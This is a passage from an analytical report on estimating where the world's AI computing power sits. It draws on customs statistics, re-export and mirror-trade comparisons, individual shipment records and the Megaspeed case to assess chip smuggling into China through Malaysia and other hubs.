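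The TPU row is the least certain but has the biggest effect. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, equal to 2 million H100e, or 2.5 each. The $12,000 price is Epoch's earlier estimate of what Google paid for its newest model, and the current price may be higher. Even at twice that price, a dollar spent on TPUs would buy more than twice as much computing power as a dollar spent on B200s, because Nvidia's profit margin is much larger than Broadcom's. Customs data do not separate TPUs from Nvidia chips, so the analyst has to take the mix from company accounts. Treating every chip as an Nvidia chip would understate the computing power of the countries where Google has its data centres.

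### Chips that China makes and keeps

The "domestic production" in Epoch's data matters most for China, where Huawei's Ascend chips do not appear in import records, though their parts may. Until the United States tightened its controls, Huawei relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported memory. An analyst who counts those dies as AI chips exported from Taiwan and then adds Huawei's production counts the same chips twice.

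Part of China's 10% share comes from its own factories. For Huawei alone, You and colleagues estimate 180,000 H100e for 2024, with a range of 130,000 to 240,000, on top of the 530,000 for 2025. Together that is about 3.6% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. An estimate from customs records alone would therefore have left out over a third of the computing power now attributed to China, and more if other Chinese chipmakers are included.

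The 2025 estimates differ in the number of chips and the mix of models. The table compares four of them, including one from the brokerage Bernstein. The last column applies Epoch's average speeds to each estimate.

| Estimate for 2025 | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 554,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 391,000 |
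| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of either model | | 70,000 to 153,000 |

Bernstein estimates only an eighth fewer chips than Epoch but a quarter less computing power, because it expects fewer of the faster model. You and colleagues prefer SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C because that firm publishes far more detail, while the other estimates appear only as numbers in news reports. The reason is sensible, but much of the result then depends on one firm's work. If the Commerce Department's figure covered all of Huawei's production, China's share of the world total would be about two percentage points lower.

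Huawei is also no longer the only major Chinese producer. According to the IDC figures, Chinese buyers received 1.016 million non-GPU AI accelerators in the first half of 2026. Huawei supplied 572,000 of them, and Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin together supplied about 390,000. A production estimate limited to Huawei and Cambricon would leave out T-Head and Kunlunxin, which together may ship hundreds of thousands of chips a year.

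This problem is likely to shrink for the world total. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. The problem may well grow for China's total, because export controls have left China with few other legal sources. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that only about 40,000 licensed H200s had reached the mainland by November 2026, which is as many chips as Huawei ships in two weeks by IDC's count.

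### Comparison with company-based estimates

Epoch estimates from customs data that 72% of the world's computing power is in the United States, and from ownership data that five American companies own 71%. The second figure doesn't confirm the first, because it describes ownership rather than location and leaves out other American companies, such as CoreWeave. If American companies together owned 80% of the world's computing power and kept a tenth of their share abroad, 72% of the world total would be American-owned and in the United States. The two figures are compatible, but many other pairs of figures would be too.

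The United States' share of new computing power in the first half of the year, estimated from customs data, was 78%. Customers with American headquarters also provided 78% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026, but that figure is in dollars, covers only Nvidia's own sales and classifies customers by headquarters.

ChinaTalk's tally puts China's share of world computing power at 9%, close to the customs-based estimate of 10%. About half of ChinaTalk's figure is domestic production, which cannot be checked against trade data, and both estimates have to rely on the same small group of analysts for that part. ChinaTalk also takes its world total from Epoch. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if the two estimates had used separate records.

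The two approaches are most independent on the question of where American chips go. Customs officials record the countries a shipment leaves and enters, whatever the buyer's headquarters or billing address, so Nvidia's change of accounting method in 2025 could not affect their figures. Customs data also allow a rough check of the American total. Importers declared $143.2 billion of processing units entering the US in the first half of 2026, or about $72 billion a quarter, and Nvidia reported American revenue of $63.8 billion in the quarter to April. Imports also include ordinary servers and TPUs, while Nvidia's revenue includes chips that never entered the country, so the similarity only shows that the two figures are on the same scale. It would still be hard to explain if the US share of the world's chips were, say, 40%.

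A third approach is to count the machines themselves. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts about 75% of the computing power in its database in the United States and 15% in China as of March 2025, with only marginal shares in Britain, Germany and Japan. The database covers perhaps 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so a few missing sites could easily explain the difference from the customs-based shares. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's data on these systems, treats the Chinese figures as a lower bound because so little is public about China's facilities. China's larger share in the database is therefore a reason not to treat a 10% share as a ceiling.

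These location figures exclude the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China, but only the smuggled chips belong in its national stock.

### Whether the 10% already includes smuggled chips

Epoch's summary of its results mentions that the 10% figure includes Chinese-made chips but does not mention smuggled ones. The figure appears to include many of those too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) finds evidence of nearly 300,000 smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself. Legal imports and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the world total. Adding Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling, 660,000 H100e, raises the share to just over 9%.

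By mid-2026, legal sources account for even less. If the recent growth rate held, the world total had passed 30 million H100e, so a 10% share would be about 3 million. Licensed H200s added almost nothing, and Huawei's 572,000 chips would add about 440,000 H100e even if all of them were 910Cs. Including the 1.2 million from before 2026, legal sources total about 1.7 million. Production by smaller Chinese companies could explain some of the gap, and so could ordinary servers and parts that the analysts mistook for AI hardware, but smuggling is the most likely explanation for much of it.

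Customs data can include smuggled chips. A chip sent to China in breach of American export controls is not necessarily illegal to import under Chinese law, so the importer may have no reason to hide it from Chinese customs. The gap that Juniewicz found between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade may be an example. When neither side declares the goods correctly, the chips stay in the figures for the last country that recorded their arrival, and that country's estimated share is too high.

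Epoch AI states that the Chinese total in its company-based ownership data leaves out smuggled chips, so an analyst who wants to count all the chips in China has to add them. But adding the same 660,000 H100e to the customs-based 10% would probably count many chips twice.

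## Re-exports and the mismatch between two countries' trade figures

A smuggled chip can be counted in both China's total, because the importer declared it there, and Malaysia's, because nobody recorded that it had left. Lawful trade causes the same double count whenever a hub such as Singapore, Malaysia or Hong Kong imports chips and sends them on. Analysts try to correct this by subtracting a hub's re-exports from its imports, and they look for missing re-exports by comparing the hub's records with its partners'. For both, they need to know how officials decide which country a shipment came from or is going to.

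### How officials choose the partner country

Customs statistics list each shipment under a partner country. The United Nations Statistics Division's *Partner Country* (2010), a workshop presentation on the UN's rules, distinguishes three ways of choosing it. The country of origin is where the goods were made or last substantially changed. The country of consignment is where the goods were sent from to the importing country, provided they were not sold and their legal status did not change on the way. The last known destination is the final country the exporter knows the goods will go to. Under the UN's rules, countries should list imports by origin and exports by last known destination.

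Suppose that a factory in Taiwan ships a server to a distributor in Singapore, which then sells it to a data centre in Malaysia. If everyone follows the rules, the records look like this:

| Record | Rule | Partner country |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's export | Last known destination | Singapore |
| Singapore's import | Origin | Taiwan |
| Singapore's re-export | Last known destination | Malaysia |
| Malaysia's import | Origin | Taiwan |

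Malaysia has recorded a server as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan has no matching export to Malaysia, so an analyst comparing the two would find a server missing even though nobody made a mistake or hid anything. If Malaysia also records Singapore as the country of consignment, the analyst can match the import to Singapore's re-export. The UN Statistics Division recommends recording the country of consignment partly for this reason.

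Each country also sets its own rules of origin, so officials in two countries may disagree about whether a server built in Malaysia around Taiwanese GPUs is Malaysian or Taiwanese.

The recorded destination depends on what the exporter knows or is willing to declare. In US statistics, the destination is the country where somebody will use or further process the goods, as far as the shipper knows at the time. If a buyer in Malaysia lies about its plans, an honest American exporter will declare Malaysia, and the statistics will still show Malaysia after the chips reach China.

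### Free zones and goods in transit

Statisticians normally leave goods that only pass through a country out of its trade figures. A server transferred between planes in Kuala Lumpur should appear in neither Malaysia's imports nor its exports. This is appropriate for a stock estimate, because the server does not stay in Malaysia. Errors arise when officials record the arrival as an import but treat the departure as transit.

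Free zones are areas, often at ports and airports, where companies can store, repack or process foreign goods without paying import duty. Some countries count goods as imports when they enter a free zone, while others count them only when they leave the zone for the domestic market. If a country uses the later point, accelerators stored in its free zones would be part of the national stock but not of the import statistics.

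A seizure in June 2026 shows how such a shipment could distort the figures. Malaysian customs found 72 servers with AI chips, worth about $13 million, in the free trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport (The Next Web, *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export*, 2026). The shipment was declared as computer components and was about to leave for another Asian country. A customs official said the shippers had listed Malaysia as a transit point to get round restrictions (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). If the servers had left, Malaysia's statistics would have shown either an export of components or no export.

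The three Asian hubs distort a count of final holdings in different ways. Singapore is a centre for distributors as well as for invoicing. Customs data avoid the distortion from invoicing that affected Nvidia's accounts, but they still include servers that distributors forward to other countries. Taipei Times (2025) reported that in March 2025 Singapore was investigating where a group of servers had ended up after companies shipped them on to Malaysia.

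Hong Kong keeps its own trade statistics, separate from mainland China's, and much of what it imports goes on to the mainland. But some chips, such as the H200s in storage, stay in Hong Kong, and others may go elsewhere. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identifies several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. At least one says it got the chips from Malaysia. An analyst who assigned all of Hong Kong's imports to China would count those chips as China's too.

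Malaysia is the hardest of the three to estimate, because it is both a hub and a place where companies install a lot of AI hardware.

### The net imports of a hub

For a country that makes no AI chips, the usual estimate of what it has added to its stock is:

**net imports = imports − exports − re-exports**

If officials fail to record some of the chips that leave a country, the estimate of the country's stock still includes them. The size of this error depends on how many chips the country re-exports. In the table, three countries each import 100,000 accelerators, and officials in each fail to record 10% of the chips that leave.

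| | Keeps 80% | Keeps 20% | Keeps 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that leave | 20,000 | 80,000 | 95,000 |
| Recorded departures | 18,000 | 72,000 | 85,500 |
| Estimated stock | 82,000 | 28,000 | 14,500 |
| True stock | 80,000 | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Phantom chips | 2,000 | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Overestimate | 2.5% | 40% | 190% |

Customs records therefore give a good estimate of a country's stock when it keeps most of its chips, but records of the same quality become useless for this purpose when it keeps few. Epoch AI mentions a possible example involving a single company. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it imported.

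If the receiving country records the chips as arriving, both countries count them and the world total is too high. If it does not, the world total is right but the chips are attributed to the wrong country. If national estimates add up to more chips than were ever made, that is therefore a sign that some re-exports are missing.

Working in dollars can cause the opposite error. Suppose a hub imports 100 chips at $30,000 each and re-exports 80 of them at $36,000, after a 20% dealer markup. Its net imports are $3 million minus $2.88 million, or $120,000. At $30,000 a chip, that looks like 4 chips, when the hub has 20. With a 30% markup, net imports would be negative, and an analyst who has only values could conclude that the hub has no stock.

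### Comparing both countries' records

A mirror comparison checks one country's recorded exports against its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. It is useful for AI chips because a smuggler must deceive officials in both countries to make the records match, but may have a reason to deceive those in only one.

The two figures hardly ever match exactly, even in honest trade. There are four common reasons:

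- Most importing countries include freight and insurance in the value, while exporting countries leave them out. Statisticians have often allowed 10% for this across all goods. For servers, which are worth a lot for their weight, the true figure should be lower.
- Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, so the two countries count them in different years.
- Officials may use different tariff codes, as American and Taiwanese customs offices do for the same servers.
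- The two countries may name different partners, as in the example of the server that went through Singapore.

An analyst can use the trade figures themselves to put a rough limit on the first two causes of the mismatch, codes and partner rules. For codes, the analyst can add several related ones together. Partner rules take more work, because the analyst has to look for the missing goods in the records of third countries.

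When two records disagree, the importer's is usually better, since officials check imports more carefully in order to collect duty and tax. For this reason, the United States has taken its figures for exports to Canada from Canadian import records since 1990. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, statisticians still must make several adjustments before comparing the two countries' series, partly because Canada lists imports by country of origin. Members of a chip treaty could also use each other's import records to measure their exports, but negotiators should expect to write similar adjustments even for close allies.

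### The servers missing from Malaysia's exports

Juniewicz's September 2026 analysis is the main use of a mirror comparison to look for AI chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, and Juniewicz concludes that the pattern is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

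Smuggling would explain the direction of the gap as well as its size. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, so a company can bring servers in openly. Sending them on to China breaches US export controls and may attract the attention of Malaysian officials, so a smuggler has a reason to describe the servers as something else or name another destination when they leave. The importer in China may be breaking no Chinese law and can declare them as servers. China then records server imports from Malaysia that Malaysia did not record as server exports to China.

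Ordinary causes could produce a gap in the same direction, so it matters how much of the $3.2 billion they can explain. Freight, insurance and timing explain very little, even on generous assumptions:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Gap between the two records | $3.2 billion |
| Freight and insurance at 10% of Malaysia's $0.6 billion | −$0.06 billion |
| One average month of China's recorded imports ($3.8 billion ÷ 24) | −$0.16 billion |
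| Gap that remains | about $3.0 billion |

The allowance for timing is generous because servers that left Malaysia in December 2025 and reached China in January would narrow the gap. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times the value of the servers to account for the whole gap.

Different tariff codes are a more serious possibility. If Malaysian officials classified the same machines as computer parts, Malaysia's recorded server exports would be too low even if nobody had done anything wrong. An analyst could check this by adding up all the computer codes on both sides. But if the gap then disappeared, the comparison would not show whether officials had classified the machines differently or smugglers had lied about them, because false descriptions have the same effect. The servers that customs seized in June 2026 were due to be exported as "computer components". Customs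 intercepted another 30 servers at the same airport in October, which the shippers had described as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

The strongest innocent explanation is that the two countries use different rules to identify trading partners. China's published statistics normally list imports by country of origin, so the $3.8 billion would be servers that importers declared as made in Malaysia. Some servers are made there. The Taiwanese company Wiwynn, for example, assembles them in Johor. If a Malaysian factory sells servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which then sells them on to the mainland, Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia. A large trade of this kind could create a gap of billions of dollars without any smuggling. If it did, Malaysia's recorded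 server exports to Hong Kong or Singapore would have to be large enough to include the missing $3 billion.

The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. A server assembled in Taiwan and diverted through Malaysia should appear in Chinese statistics as an import from Taiwan, so it would not contribute to the gap. For diverted servers to make up most of the $3.2 billion, either Malaysian factories must have assembled many of them or importers must have declared Malaysia as the origin of machines built elsewhere. Both are plausible, particularly the second, since an importer who knows only the Malaysian seller may list Malaysia as the origin.

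China's recorded imports of chipmaking tools from Southeast Asia have also risen, which an analyst quoted by KrASIA attributes mainly to American toolmakers expanding their factories in Malaysia and Singapore. New factories could likewise explain why China buys more servers from Malaysia, but not why Malaysia has no record of selling them, unless the servers go through a third country.

#### What the gap shows about chips

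Even if $3.2 billion of servers went to China unrecorded, customs data do not show which processors they contained. Some may have been ordinary servers, and others may have contained H20s, which needed no US licence for most of the period. A company might also omit a lawful shipment from its Malaysian declarations, or misdescribe it, to avoid tax or paperwork. It is therefore an inference that the unrecorded servers contained smuggled AI chips, though a reasonable one, because $3.2 billion would buy around 320,000 ordinary servers at $10,000 each, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to hide so many.

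Other evidence confirms that the route exists. *US charges man with smuggling $300mn of AI servers to China* (Popa, 2026) reports that in October 2026 American prosecutors charged a California man, Greg Lui, with smuggling over $300 million of GPU servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore on false paperwork. If the allegations are true and all the shipments took place in 2024–25, his operation would account for nearly a tenth of the gap. The two airport seizures are less useful for judging the scale, because they total about $25 million, less than 1% of the gap, and happened after the period it covers.

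If the missing servers were all eight-GPU H100 machines at about $300,000 each, there were roughly 10,700 of them, containing about 85,000 H100e. That is 13% of the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The two estimates are compatible, since Malaysia is only one route and the comparison misses servers that both countries recorded wrongly, for instance as components, or did not record at all. The $3.2 billion gap is neither an upper nor a lower limit on smuggling through Malaysia.

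An overcount of 85,000 H100e in China's stock equals about 0.4% of the world total at the end of 2025, which is too little to affect most treaty thresholds. The same overcount would matter far more in an estimate for Malaysia.

### Malaysia's import surge in 2025

A rise in a hub's imports is much weaker evidence of smuggling than a gap between two records, but it can attract more attention. Taiwanese figures showed shipments to Malaysia of $2.74 billion in April 2025 and $6.45 billion in the first four months of that year, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The article describes the goods as GPUs and reports the suspicion that Malaysia was becoming a transshipment hub for Nvidia chips bound for China.

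The size of the increase in Malaysia's GPU imports depends on the periods compared. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives that percentage for April, but it measures the change from April 2023, when imports were only about $80 million. For March, it gives an increase of 366% over one year and 55,117% over two; the two-year increase is so large because imports in March 2023 were just $3.4 million. Comparing totals for longer periods is more informative and still shows very fast growth. According to Notebookcheck's *Malaysia GPU imports jump 3,400 percent amid stockpiling and trans-shipment scrutiny*, imports in the first four months of 2025 were 32% above those for the whole of 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $4.9 billion.

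The word "GPU" is also doubtful. The figures reached the press through a post on the social network X. A month earlier, when the researcher Lennart Heim drew attention to the March figure of $1.87 billion, Tom's Hardware called the goods "computer systems". The later totals seem to be the same series under a narrower name, since subtracting $1.12 billion for January, $1.87 billion for March and $2.74 billion for April leaves a plausible figure of about $0.7 billion for February. A category for computer systems would include ordinary servers and other computers as well as AI servers.

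Taiwan's figures cover only what it sent to Malaysia, so they would be the same whether the servers went into data centres in Johor or on to China. TrendForce acknowledges that the final destination was unclear.

Companies also had good reasons to ship servers to Malaysia and keep them there. Malaysia was building data centres quickly. Approved data-centre investment rose from 1.25 billion ringgit in 2021 to 95.8 billion in the first half of 2026, or 43.9% of all approved investment, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. Tom's Hardware suggests that buyers were also hurrying to get their hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May 2025.

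A rough calculation suggests that Malaysia's data centres had enough power capacity for the servers. If the whole $6.45 billion was spent on eight-GPU H100 servers, it covered about 21,500 servers containing 172,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would need about 260 megawatts. According to Teoh, Malaysia's data centres had a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts by November 2026. Capacity was lower in spring 2025, and other machines use much of it, so the calculation does not show that the servers stayed in Malaysia, but it does mean that diversion is not needed to explain where they could have gone.

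The mirror comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the surge could have gone to China. Taiwan shipped about $11.3 billion of this equipment to Malaysia in the 16 months to April 2025. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers from those shipments, it would be 28% of their value, and a smaller share of shipments over the full two years. Other routes out of Malaysia, or servers that neither country recorded correctly, could raise the figure. But on this evidence, most of the hardware probably stayed in Malaysia, and an analyst who treated the whole surge as smuggling would have overstated China's stock by more than an analyst who ignored smuggling through Malaysia would have understated it.

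Chinese companies could drive Malaysia's chip imports by renting data-centre capacity there, even if no chips went on to China. Industry estimates reported by Teoh suggest that about half of Malaysia's data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Some people who suspected a connection with China may therefore have correctly identified who was using the chips but been mistaken about where the chips were.

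### Malaysia's export permits

Malaysia's government had little information of its own about where the chips went. Fortune (2025) reported that the United States asked it in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. The trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Abdul Aziz, said Washington wanted to be sure that servers reached their intended data centres and did not "suddenly move to another ship". He set up a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules.

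Since July 2025, Malaysia has required companies to hold a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. The requirement therefore applies to servers like those in the airport's free zone, which trade statistics might leave out. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that customs officers were closing in on a suspected smuggling syndicate when they made the October seizure. The public learns little from such enforcement. Popular AI's *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers* (2026) notes that officials gave the number of servers and their value but withheld the country of origin, the destination and the chips' manufacturer.

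Permit records could be much more useful than export statistics for estimating Malaysia's stock. They cover only AI chips, so an analyst would not have to separate out laptops and ordinary servers. If Malaysia published quarterly totals by chip model and destination, anyone could subtract lawful departures from arrivals in chips or H100e instead of dollars, so the dealers' markup would no longer matter. The destination country could also check the totals against its own records.

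But permit records omit chips that left without a permit. The permit requirement also began too late for the 2025 surge, because any server that arrived in April and left in June didn't need one. In November 2026, 16 months after the rule took effect, the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had since left, and if so, whether legally. A deputy minister told parliament on 19 November that other enforcement agencies would help with the review (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

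Arrivals have been less well documented than departures, because Malaysia has no import licence for AI chips and does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The US rule of November 2026, which extended licensing to Malaysia, could fill much of that gap if exporters also reported what they had shipped. If they reported delivering 50,000 chips to Malaysia and the permits showed 5,000 leaving, about 45,000 should still be in the country, at sites named in the licence applications. The trade ministry already makes regular verification visits to data centres, so its inspectors could count the machines and compare the total with that figure.

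## Records of individual shipments

A shipment record is an entry for a single consignment, taken either from the declaration a trader files with customs or from a bill of lading, the receipt a carrier issues for the goods. Outsiders can often learn from it who sent a particular server to Malaysia and which chips were in it, which they cannot learn from trade statistics or permit totals. Some governments release these records or let data firms such as ImportGenius obtain them. The firms sell them mostly to businesses looking for suppliers and customers, but journalists and researchers also search the databases for shipments of restricted chips.

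### Which countries the records cover

The main public studies of AI chip shipments rely on individual customs entries from Vietnam, India, Malaysia and Indonesia. Taiwan, Singapore, Hong Kong and mainland China matter at least as much to the trade, but they generally publish totals by tariff code and keep individual entries confidential, as do Japan and the European Union. The United States releases manifest details for arriving ships but not for aircraft, which usually carry AI servers.

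One country's records can reveal some of what its trading partner keeps confidential. For example, a server that Taiwan sends to Vietnam appears in Vietnam's import entries. But a server that goes from Taiwan to Singapore and then to Hong Kong may leave no public entry. Researchers will therefore tend to find more smuggling through Vietnam than through Singapore, even if more chips go through Singapore.

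### What an entry contains

A typical entry gives the date, sender, recipient, tariff code and a description of the goods in the trader's own words, usually with a quantity, weight and value. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner, also known as INPACT, used such entries to identify six shipments of Nvidia A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, bound for two Chinese companies. The table shows what the group learned about the two routes.

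| | Through Vietnam | Through Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | July and October 2024 | February and March 2025 |
| Sender | Etron Vietnam Technologies | United Despatch Agent, a freight forwarder |
| Recipient | Elb International, Hong Kong | Chengdu Huo Feng Technology |
| Goods | 8 A100s and 16 A100s | "A100 GPU baseboard" and "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100" |
| Who the recipient is | Subsidiary of Suzhou Etron, an electronics maker listed in Shanghai | Unknown, apart from an address in Chengdu |

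These entries are useful because they include a product description. An A100 on a card can have the same tariff code as a gaming card, but the words "NVIDIA A100" identify the model. An analyst can then look up the model's speed and calculate that the 24 chips from Vietnam equal about 8 H100e, without guessing at prices or at how much of the trade is AI hardware.

### How the entries can mislead

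Traders write the descriptions, which can be wrong. Nvidia has never made a "GeForce" H100, because GeForce is its gaming brand. All Eyes on Wagner suspects deliberate mislabelling, but a clerk's carelessness seems at least as likely, since a smuggler hiding an H100 would presumably not write "H100" on the form. The servers that Malaysian customs seized in 2026 were described as computer or electric components, so a search for Nvidia's model names would have missed them. Such searches find shipments by people who were honest, careless or unaware of the rules, which may be a small and unrepresentative share of the total.

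The number of chips in a shipment can also be unclear. A "baseboard" can carry four or eight A100s, so an entry for one baseboard may mean eight chips. Some descriptions name the server but not its processors. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* describes Chinese tax invoices for 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers, which the Chinese firm Sharetronic sold to a subsidiary in Shenzhen for $92 million. The invoices do not show which chips were inside, although every option for those models needed a US licence. The price, about $300,000 per server, gives some indication of the number, because an eight-GPU H100 machine costs about that much. The servers therefore probably held about 2,500 chips in total.

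The same chip can also appear in several entries. All Eyes on Wagner found that Indian companies imported A100s from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan, and that a company in Mumbai sold A100s to Malaysian firms. If one of those chips then went to China, it could appear in four entries.

The names in shipment records are also unreliable. The sender on the Malaysian route was a freight forwarder, so the records do not identify the actual supplier. Recipients can be shell companies, or genuine companies that lie about their plans. In Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Singapore's law minister describes a case in which suspects allegedly misled server suppliers about who would use the machines.

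### The C4ADS studies

In September 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, published a larger study. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025 (C4ADS, 2026). The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average, which is a little less than the price of one eight-GPU server.

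C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were hidden inside multimillion-dollar contracts, and the institutions bought them through companies without the usual credentials. These records supplement the shipment data because a contract names the final user, whereas an export entry may name only a trading company in Hong Kong.

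Both totals are almost certainly too low, as C4ADS acknowledges. The procurement search covered about six months, and the researchers counted only chips that the documents named. In earlier work for The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips. The researchers could find these shipments only because the paperwork included the chip's name.

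### Megaspeed: 136,000 chips imported, 86,000 counted

The shipment records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, involve far more chips. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s alleged links to Chinese spy* (2026). It had belonged to a Chinese gaming group. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that its founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang, sold it in November 2023 to a company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later it became an official Nvidia cloud partner.

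Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to add up Megaspeed's imports. From 2023 to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing about 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them Blackwells. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued machines equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs, according to the Bloomberg report quoted by Epoch AI. That left about 50,000 chips, or 37% of the imports, unaccounted for. Epoch AI, which uses the gap in its smuggling estimate, counts the unaccounted-for chips as about 111,000 H100 equivalents because most seem to be Blackwells.

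The gap does not show that the chips went to China. Some may have been in warehouses, at sites Nvidia had not visited, or awaiting installation. Late deliveries could also explain much of the gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports a later Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia in November 2025 alone. If the 136,000 includes these chips and Nvidia made its count before they arrived, they account for about a third of the missing chips.

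Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips those warehouses held. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they held nothing belonging to Megaspeed, and Nvidia would not comment on this. An inspection report listing sites and serial numbers would have been stronger evidence than these general assurances.

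Stanciuc also reports that Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found this count 50,000 too low. This shortfall is in reported sales, whereas the earlier gap, also 50,000, is in chips on site. The two may involve many of the same chips, so adding them to get 100,000 could count some chips twice.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company hired an American law firm to review its compliance and lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could resolve the question if Megaspeed published the results by site and chip model. The count will be harder now than it would have been in 2025, because some of the machines have probably moved. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain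 Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that Bridge Data Centres replaced Megaspeed with another tenant at its Malaysian site.

#### What investigators found later

The authorities have not established where Megaspeed's chips are. *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* (Chuah, 2026) reports that the company's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025. *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking chips, including Speedmatrix's, for re-exports, and that the ministry has denied ever clearing the company. On 23 November the United States put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, along with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary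 of Alibaba that rents computing power from Megaspeed.

A few days later, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwells at a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed's founder. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the 72-chip system. *Gigabyte Traces Banned Nvidia Blackwell Chips Found in Shanghai* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Gigabyte checked the serial numbers against its records and found that it had shipped the equipment to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. A serial number is much better evidence of a route than a customs description because it identifies one particular machine.

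It is still weak evidence about Megaspeed's missing chips. Gigabyte did not name the customer, and Epoch AI notes that Megaspeed's known suppliers were Nvidia and Aivres, a server maker in California. Even if the machine came from Megaspeed, its 72 chips would be less than 0.2% of the 50,000.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told members of Congress that US authorities first sought records about Megaspeed in late 2024, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requested a broad set of sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). Sales records could show which chips Nvidia's partners supplied and when, so the government has probably had better information than the public for over a year. Nvidia now says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the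 GB300s that arrived in November, unless the ban failed to stop other companies from supplying the chips.

### Matching orders with imports

Megaspeed's internal documents help to explain that delivery. Reuters reviewed 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, with a total value of $13.3 billion. It could not establish which deals went ahead or who used all the equipment. But three of the records, two from Reuters' review as described in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) and one from Malaysian customs, fit together closely:

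| Record | Date | Quantity | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | July 2025 | 249 GB300 "computing modules" | $804 million |
| Malaysian import records | November 2025 | At least 17,544 GB300 chips | $787 million |
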